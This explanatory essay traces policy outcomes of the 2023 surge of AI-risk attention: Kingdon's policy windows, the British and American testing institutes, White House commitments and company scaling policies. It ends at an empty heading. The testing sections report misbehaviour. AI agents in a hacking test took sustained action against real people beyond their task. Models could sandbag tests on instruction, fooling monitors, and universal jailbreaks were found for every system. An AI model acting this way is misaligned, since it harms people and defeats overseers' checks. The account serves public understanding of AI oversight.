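# What the 2023 surge of attention to AI risk produced, and what it did not

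## What happened in 2023 and how to judge what lasted

The 2023 surge of attention to AI risk was a rise in public and government concern about severe harm from artificial intelligence. It began in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and lasted until the end of 2023. Some researchers had warned for years that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass deaths, very large damage or the loss of human control over AI systems, with human extinction as the extreme case. Few people in government had spent much time on the idea, but within a year it had reached the White House, the US Senate and a summit of 28 countries. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), who thought the new priority a mistake, wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, "This is the year extinction risk from AI went mainstream."

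### The surge in dates

- In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gained more than a million users within five days, as TIME (2023) recounted in a review of the year's AI policy.
- On 22 March 2023 the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
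- On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI systems.
- On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority; the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the best-known names.
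- On 21 July seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, 63 pages of instructions to federal agencies on the most powerful models and also on jobs, civil rights and privacy.
- On 1 November officials from 28 countries, the United States and China among them, met company leaders at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, where the countries signed a declaration on the risks of powerful AI.

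### What people wanted done

The demands of 2023 varied widely in scale. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers proposals ranging from safety practices inside a single laboratory to a permanent halt to AI development. It helps to sort them by how many people had to agree before each could be carried out.

A company can test its own model for dangerous abilities before release. Altman said at the May hearing that OpenAI had already spent more than six months doing this with GPT-4, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. In July the seven companies promised to let independent experts do part of this testing, to share information about risks with governments and with one another, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived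 copy of the White House announcement, lists all eight promises.

Other demands required government action, mostly legislation. Besides the pause, the signatories of the March letter wanted new AI regulators, official tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, a system of audits, legal liability for harm, and public money for technical safety research. Altman asked for standards built around specific dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto outside computers, with independent auditors to check the results. A president can order some of this alone, but the experts TIME consulted after Biden signed the October order thought it had reached the limits of presidential power and that anything more forceful would have to come from Congress.

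Under a licensing rule, a developer needs government permission before training or releasing certain models. Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified alongside Altman, preferred something like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, in which the developer has to show that the benefits outweigh the harms. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the senators who sided with Altman included Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker.

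The most ambitious demands required rival companies or rival states to act together. The signatories of the March letter wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key actor, and a government moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly by themselves. There were also calls at the Senate hearing for an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. In October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named an advisory group whose reports, according to TIME, might determine the form of a UN agency for AI.

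Many people who worried about AI disliked this agenda. On the day the extinction statement appeared, Lazar and colleagues argued that harm from people misusing AI was more likely, and would come sooner, than harm from AI acting on its own. They also suspected that rules written with rogue AI in mind would strengthen the firms whose leaders had signed the statement.

### Kingdon's policy window

Political scientists often use an explanation from John Kingdon's 1984 book about the US federal government for why most demands of this kind come to nothing, even when the problem is widely discussed. Kingdon thought that noticing a problem, working out the options and choosing one went on separately, each at its own speed and in no fixed order, and he called these activities streams. In the textbook picture of government, they happen in sequence, with a politician noticing a problem, officials working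 out the options, and the politician picking the best one. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains each stream clearly.

The problem stream is the competition for policymakers' attention, which comes and goes suddenly. Policymakers take seriously only a fraction of the problems they could address. Dramatic events, persuasive stories and what was already at the back of people's minds influence that choice far more than any objective measure of importance.

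The policy stream is the supply of proposals. Researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest groups circulate and soften ideas for years. A proposal survives if specialists think it would work and can accept its values, if its cost looks tolerable, and if the public and elected politicians seem likely to go along with it. Nobody can do all this in the few months that attention lasts, so the work has to come first. Advocates then wait with a finished proposal for a problem they can attach it to. Kingdon called the people who do this well policy entrepreneurs.

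The politics stream covers whether those in power have the motive and opportunity to act, which depends on the national mood, pressure from interest groups, the balance in the legislature and changes of government.

A policy window is the short period when all three line up. Cairney and Zahariadis stress that many windows open and most close before anyone uses them.

The scheme fits 2023 rather well. ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it filled the problem stream very quickly. The politics were unusually favorable too. The policy researcher Anton Leicht points out in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that politicians in 2023 knew how little they understood about AI and welcomed outside experts, who could deliver their warnings along with the explanation. He thinks this worked only once, because first impressions cannot be repeated. Finished proposals, however, were in short supply.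 Testing was already company practice, but licensing was much less developed, as one Senate exchange showed. Altman said that a licensing rule could apply above a set amount of training computation, which would be simple, or above a set level of capability, which would be more accurate but harder to define. Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities. Altman first offered to send an answer later, and when pressed suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. Marcus, asked which international body should take the lead, replied, "I'm still feeling my way on that issue." These answers were honest, but they were also a sign that the proposals had not been through the years of softening that Kingdon describes.

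The mood had turned by May 2025, when Altman told the Senate that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) remarked on how far this was from his testimony two years earlier. In December 2024, Leicht (2024) had already concluded in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the policy window had been too small for safety advocates' ambitions. Such windows can reopen, however, and in September 2026 Lehane (2026) used Kingdon's term in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which asked Congress on behalf of OpenAI for mandatory national safety requirements.

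Kingdon's idea has limits as a tool. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who favour the framework, notes that Kingdon built it to explain how issues get onto the agenda, and that other scholars added later stages such as implementation. It also reports the complaint that researchers share the framework's vocabulary without sharing definitions. It is easy to explain any failed proposal afterwards by saying that the streams did not meet. The framework also began as a description of Washington, where power is divided. A British prime minister with a majority in Parliament needs far less luck, which may partly explain why Rishi Sunak could turn an idea into a working government institute within the year. The idea of a window is most useful as a guide to what to look for, above all whether a workable proposal existed before the attention came, but it does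 not measure what the attention left behind.

### Testing for durability

A measure is durable if it is still in force or in use after the government has changed and public attention has fallen.

One test of whether a measure will last is whether it binds anyone. A statute with fines binds companies until a legislature repeals it. An executive order binds federal agencies, but the next president can withdraw it. The July commitments were voluntary and had no legal force, so the companies could stop following them. Another test is whether the measure depends on continued funding. A government body that tests AI models needs staff and computers every year, and a government that has lost interest can cut its budget without closing it.

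The third part of the test is survival under new leadership. Both of the governments most active in 2023 have since changed hands, the British in 2024 and the American in January 2025. Leicht found at the end of 2024 that Britain's new Labour government had mostly kept its Conservative predecessor's commitments.

The last test is whether anyone used the measure when concern rose again in 2026. A rule can stay in force for years without affecting anything, and renewed concern shows whether officials and companies use it. Lehane, for instance, treated frontier safety laws in California and New York as models that Congress could adopt for the whole country.

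Survival, use and legal form can conflict as signs that a measure has lasted, and survival and use deserve more weight. If companies keep up a voluntary practice and lawmakers later write it into a statute, it has lasted in a more important sense than a law that nobody enforces. A useless rule can also last for decades, so durability doesn't show that a measure has made AI safer, which is much harder to establish.

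### Testing for causation

The second test is whether the surge produced the measure, which depends on what would have happened without the surge.

Dates can show that a measure did not originate in the 2023 surge. The European Union announced its plan for a comprehensive AI law in April 2021, about nineteen months before ChatGPT, so the events of 2023 cannot be the reason the law exists. The US standards agency released its voluntary framework for managing AI risk about six months before the July commitments, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). That was at the very start of the surge, far too early for the framework to be a product of the pause letter or the Senate hearing. Still, an existing plan can change under pressure. In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on extra duties for models trained with very large amounts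 of computation. It is therefore usually more informative to ask how the surge changed a measure's timing, content or strength than whether it caused the measure.

It is harder to separate the effects of the alarm from those of the products, because the two arrived together. A 2023 forum post, *Risk Awareness Moments*, credited much of the shift in public debate about AI safety to the abilities and obvious faults of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. If that is right, the chatbots themselves caused some of what looks like the effect of open letters and expert testimony. The fair comparison for judging the alarm's effect is with a world in which companies release the same products on the same dates but governments do not come to worry much about catastrophe.

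Even without the surge, governments would hardly have ignored AI, but they would probably have aimed their policies at other harms. At the May 2023 hearing, senators also asked about local news, elections, copyright, children and languages other than English, and Lazar and colleagues were urging governments to put present harms first. Measures directed at loss of control or AI-assisted weapons are therefore better evidence of the surge's influence than measures on discrimination or privacy, which grew out of older concerns.

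Biden's executive order does well on the test of causation but fails the test of durability. The White House promised it in July 2023, in the middle of the surge, and the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) includes systems that could escape human control through deception in its definition of the models that most concerned the administration. Some other parts, such as the passages on civil rights, built on earlier work. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack. The revocation did not end everything agencies had built under the order. In a further order that month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), Trump told officials to review every action taken under the revoked one, so the fate of each would be decided separately.

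## Government institutes that test AI models

In November 2023, the US Commerce Department set up a small group to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and the group outlived Biden's order. Britain founded a larger one the same month, and several other governments followed. People usually call these bodies AI safety institutes, although by late 2026 neither the British nor the American one had "safety" in its name. Their job is to find out what a model can do and tell the government. Neither the British nor the American institute can stop a company from releasing a model, which takes a decision by another authority.

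### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, partly to give Britain some capability of its own in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that run chatbots. In June ministers made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, its chair. He had called for a slower race to "God-like AI" in a Financial Times essay that April, and under him the taskforce concentrated on severe risks. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. At the Bletchley summit in November, Sunak replaced it with a permanent AI Safety Institute, and leading companies agreed that governments could test their models before release.

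Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Kyle said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office. Otherwise the renaming changed less than one might expect. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, still has a chapter on loss of control, and it also covers people's emotional reliance on chatbots, which has little to do with national security. In mid-2026 AISI still listed Ian Hogarth as its chair, along with more than 100 technical staff.

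The renaming gave the institute no legal powers. In November 2024 Kyle had promised a law that would make the companies' testing agreements binding and separate the institute from the department. By mid-2026 AISI was still part of the department, and in September companies were still sharing models with it voluntarily, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

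### The US institute and its two renamings

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate AI. The institute was to develop testing methods, write guidance and examine models itself. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it and the British institute jointly tested a new model from each company.

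In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had been presented as national security, and added, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*), although the institute had only ever issued voluntary guidance. The founding director, Elizabeth Kelly, had already left in February. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for hacking, biological and chemical dangers. It also began assessing foreign AI systems, and in September it published an unflattering evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

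CAISI's name changed again in 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By mid-October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of the order. There is no sign that the renaming gave the center any new powers, but who ran it, what it published and whom its staff answered to did change that year.

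### Institutes in other countries

Japan opened an institute in February 2024. Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed later that year, and France in early 2025. Most of these institutes are small and belong to an existing research or standards organization. The European Union's equivalent is the AI Office, which, unlike the rest, also enforces a law.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link these bodies, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also dropping the word "safety".

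The new name fits the network's work, which is mostly about testing methods. Several institutes run the same tests on the same model, in different languages or with different software around it, and compare the results. If two competent teams get different results, the test is not yet good enough to base a policy on. The early exercises used models that anyone could download, and later ones tested AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. The network has no authority over companies, and each government still arranges access to unreleased models directly with each company.

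### How a test works

A government test starts with the company agreeing to it. The British arrangement is voluntary, and so is the framework that the White House completed in August 2026 for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The company and the government then have to agree on which version of the model the testers get. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add monitoring software that catches harmful answers. Testers need these safeguards switched off to find out what a model is capable of, and switched on to attack the safeguards and find out how well they work.

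AISI tests models for skill at hacking, knowledge of chemistry and biology, the ability to do long tasks unsupervised, and abilities that might help a model escape human control. It also examines the strength of safeguards and the effects of models on users and society. The simplest tests are sets of questions that a computer can mark. In biology and chemistry, AISI compares the model's score with that of people who hold doctorates in the subject, who get only about 40 to 50 percent. Other tests have the model work on its own in a simulated environment. AISI also runs trials in which some volunteers have help from an AI model and others have only the internet.

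A model may score badly on a test because the testers have not equipped it well. Much depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run programs, use tools and keep track of a long task. When AISI's researchers spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by almost ten percentage points. A better scaffold also reached the same performance with about 13 percent of the computation. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, particularly as outsiders may have months to find improvements that the testers missed.

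The results go to the company and to officials, and AISI also briefs allied governments. The public learns less. AISI reasonably withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks because they could help an attacker, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* mostly avoided comparing named models or developers. Its December 2026 report on two OpenAI models was more open.

If the testers find something dangerous, the company decides what to do about it. AISI accurately describes its role as supporting companies' safety decisions. Testers can show a company's engineers a way around the safeguards, wait for a repair and try again. The institute can also alert other parts of government, which may have more power. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, from roughly 50 companies to 120. *The White House is now deciding who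 gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had no authority to make these decisions itself.

Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most of its work around the end of September. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. Similar accidents happened elsewhere in the industry that year. AISI did publish the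 details of this one, but such an accident is still awkward for a safety body.

### What the tests have found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers two years of testing and more than 30 models, the newest from October 2025. In biology, models overtook the experts on AISI's open-ended questions in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored up to 60 percent higher than the experts. The trials with people are more informative, because knowing the answers to questions does not make someone able to do the work. AISI asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those using a frontier model had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible one than those with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In other AISI studies, novices with access to a model could complete difficult laboratory tasks. Models still struggled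 to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from beginning to end.

Safeguards had improved, but unevenly. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, and found one for every system it tested. For biological misuse, this took an expert about ten minutes with one model. With another model, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and required a new method of attack. Companies defend most heavily against biological misuse, and other kinds of forbidden request were often much easier to get through. How well a model was protected depended far more on how much effort the company had put into its defenses than on how capable the model was.

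The findings on loss of control were less immediately alarming. AISI tests whether models can perform the tasks needed to copy themselves across the internet, such as obtaining money and renting computers. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. But the tasks are simplified, and the models did worst at the later stages, which involve copying themselves onto a new machine and staying there. AISI's other tests would be much less reliable if models deliberately did badly on them on their own initiative. AISI found that models could do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors, but it had not caught one doing so unprompted.

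The hacking results from 2025 are now badly out of date. Even the best models then struggled with a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to break into through a long series of steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range representing a small, weakly defended company. It also succeeded on 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could do any of these tasks before April 2025.

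AISI then built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never broken in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of computing.

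Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the simulated company had no security staff watching for intruders, that a setup mistake gave the model a head start, and that the model's safeguards were off. For these reasons, a member of the public using the ordinary version could not expect the same success against a real firm. The absence of defenders seems the most important limitation, because a real company might notice an intruder within five hours. The disabled safeguards are a weaker reason to discount the result, because anyone can cheaply remove safeguards from a model whose files are free to download, and AISI's 2025 report put such models only four to eight months behind the best private ones. If that gap has not widened, attackers may have a similar model without safeguards during 2027.

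### The American center in 2026

Platformer's column describes how Mythos changed the Trump administration's attitude. In early May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. Less than a year after Lutnick's remarks about standards, the administration was relying on CAISI, which he had renamed, to review new models before their general release. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June the White House was pressing Meta to sign a similar agreement.

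The center was meanwhile losing its leaders. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke published by ABC News, reported that the government had hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent standards institute had been acting director since then. The center had also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget was about one-eighth of AISI's.

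Two former officials told Burke that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, The Information had reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the three would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration was making decisions about AI.

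This has some merit, because a small unit in a standards agency is easy to ignore. Some people Burke spoke to thought that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. Critics feared that officials would soften or bury findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Their fear is harder to dismiss now that the center has stopped publishing. Outsiders have to trust the White House because they can no longer check published findings for signs that political pressure is changing the center's conclusions.

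By the tests of durability set out earlier, the American record is mixed. The institute survived a hostile administration, and the government used it more than before when concern rose again, but it lost much of its independence. Britain's AISI also survived a change of government, but it kept publishing under its own name, including findings the companies may not have welcomed.

### The dispute over who tests first

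On 24 September 2026 Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan's account of the story, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The stated reason was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives the same reason. A senior official told Politico that the policy applied "because they're American companies".

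Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI after announcing that only a set of US organizations could use it. The company said it was working with the government to widen access. Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately responded to questions, according to the Reuters summary of that story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's tests of the two Astra models, published seven weeks later, suggest that at least OpenAI was cooperating, since an outsider would not normally be able to turn off a model's safeguards.

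The United States had a real security argument for its position. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to share, and a government may reasonably want to repair its own systems first. But it was asking companies to withhold models from a close ally's testers, who had worked jointly with their American counterparts two years earlier. The request exposed a weakness in the British arrangement: AISI had no legal claim to the models, and the companies' own government could ask them not to cooperate. Few people had discussed this in 2023, when the worry was that the companies themselves would refuse.

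### Expertise without the power to block

A good deal of evidence supports critics of voluntary testing. AISI broke the safeguards of every system it tested, and companies released the models covered in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A company can decline to take part, or hand over a model so late that testers have only a few days with it. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill may also hesitate to criticize them. There is no proof that AISI has held back criticism for this reason, but its report did not compare companies by name, so the public could not tell which had the weakest safeguards. Publishing that information might have pushed those companies to improve.

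Defenders reply that governments in early 2023 knew almost nothing about these systems except what the companies told them. Reviewing its work in 2025, AISI argued that its findings showed why government should have the ability to test models itself. The events of December 2026 support this argument, though AISI could be expected to make it. The NCSC, which had helped plan the ranges, responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Within a day of AISI's announcement, it was urging organizations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). A government without its own testers would have had to rely on OpenAI's description of its models.

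The American case also supports this reply. When the Trump administration wanted to examine models before release, it already had a body with experience in testing models and negotiating access to them. Building a new one would probably have taken many months, about as long as AI models took to progress from hacking AISI's weakest simulated company to hacking its strongest.

None of this answers the complaint that the institutes lack power, because knowing that a model is dangerous does not keep it off the market. Giving the institutes a veto could address that, but it would also give companies reason to share less and to dispute every result, and the testers would need standards of proof that the science may not yet support. A more modest change would be a legal right of access, with the decision to block a release left to a regulator or a minister. AISI could then test a model without its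 developer's consent, at least where British law applied to the company. If the US government wanted to keep an American model in the country, Britain would still have to negotiate for access.

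## Company pledges and scaling policies

Government testers cannot stop a release, so much depends on what companies have promised to do about a bad test result. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to a list of commitments at the White House. That September Anthropic published a more demanding policy, which set out in advance the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to train or release without better safeguards. Other developers later wrote their own versions.

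### The White House commitments

The seven companies promised to:

- have employees and outsiders attack each new model before release, a practice called red-teaming, to look for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking
- share information about dangerous abilities, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model
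- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and proper uses
- study risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The original July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it left out any company slightly behind the leaders. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The signatories said they would keep to the commitments until laws covering the same subjects took effect, and Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI did not cancel them.

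Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

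A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about how they protect their model weights. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect. The low score is still a fair criticism of the arrangement, because the White House had not set up a way to check whether companies were keeping their promises.

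The scores also don't show whether signing changed anything. The six best performers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety work, and might have done much of this without signing. OpenAI, for instance, had tested GPT-4 before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment. Such reports would have made the effect of signing much easier to judge.

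### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. A strict framework has four parts: a threshold of ability, a test for that ability, the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs, and a promise to stop if those safeguards are missing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which the nonprofit evaluator published in September 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals, adds that outsiders should be able to check whether the company keeps its commitments.

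Scaling policies appeal partly because people who disagree about the danger can support the same policy. Those who expect a catastrophe get a commitment to stop development if tests find a danger, while those who think the worry is premature give up little because development otherwise continues. This depends on the tests being good, and METR warned at the time that the science of such testing was very new.

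Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dated 19 September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company's models at the time needed only ASL-2 safeguards. More dangerous models, such as one with enough biological skill to help someone make a dangerous weapon, would need ASL-3.

Anthropic was to test for such abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better methods as well as extra computation, so tripling both the computation and its efficiency makes a ninefold increase. The tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. This margin was larger than the fourfold gap between tests, so in principle no model could become dangerous between tests. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version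 3.4* (2026), the company dropped the fixed sixfold margin in 2024 because the science was not good enough to determine how large a margin it needed.

If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had to have ASL-3 safeguards against both misuse and theft of the weights. If it could not put them in place in time, it would pause development and release.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. They included classifiers, which screen a user's questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing it to develop these defenses, but admitted that the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous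 results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic therefore added the safeguards as a precaution. Because it had them ready, its promise to stop was not tested.

### Where the idea came from and how it spread

ARC Evals developed the idea of a scaling policy while advising companies and others, and credited much of the intellectual content to Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety for years. The idea was therefore not simply a product of the 2023 surge. Its post on scaling policies came out a week after Anthropic's policy, but the advisory work had started earlier. ARC Evals described scaling policies as a first step that concerned labs could take on their own, and said it had not designed them for policymakers.

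Anthropic would probably have adopted something like its scaling policy without the surge. Its founders already took catastrophic risk seriously, the idea came from people close to the company, and there is no sign that a government asked for the policy. The effect on timing is harder to judge, but the surge may well have brought the policy forward by some months. By September 2023 Anthropic had already promised the White House that it would test its models for dangerous abilities, and a public commitment helped its reputation more than it would have a year earlier.

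Governments played a much larger part in spreading the idea. Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, spoke publicly about responsible scaling. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, days before the next summit, in Seoul.

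At Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that point. Companies from several countries, including China, had now made this promise, which was close to Anthropic's original one. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the results, 12 companies had frameworks.

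Anthropic gives its own example much of the credit, at least for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief executive describes how this influence works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some safety practice, Amodei asks that person to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few such messages, those companies become interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It is a plausible account of how rivals that hire the same researchers influence one another, but Amodei has an interest in its being true.

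That explanation is less convincing for Cohere, which mainly sells AI to businesses, or for G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. A simpler explanation for why such companies published frameworks when they did is that they had publicly promised to do so by a deadline. Without the 2023 surge, the series of summits that set that deadline might not have happened. Most likely, a few of the leading laboratories would have adopted scaling policies anyway, perhaps somewhat later, and most of the other companies would not have done so by 2025. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union would then have had less existing practice to draw on when they began requiring such frameworks.

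### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French nonprofit SaferAI, assessed how much each of the 12 frameworks required. They scored each one on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company looks for risks, measures them and responds to them, and who makes the decisions.

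Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve greatly by adopting what competitors had already put in writing. The largest gap was in governance, where the best existing practices together scored 75 percent and the median company 20 percent. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven companies had nothing on internal audits.

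The promise to stop had also become vague. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who would decide. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. The companies mostly tested for dangers they had already listed, such as biological weapons and hacking, and had almost no process for noticing new ones. For loss of control, they generally described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had.

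These scores depend on a demanding standard. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their procedures. One of the study's co-authors, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the proposal the criteria came from, and another group might have weighted them differently. The study grades documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. But outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal planning tools than for holding companies to account. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why.

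### Anthropic drops the promise to stop

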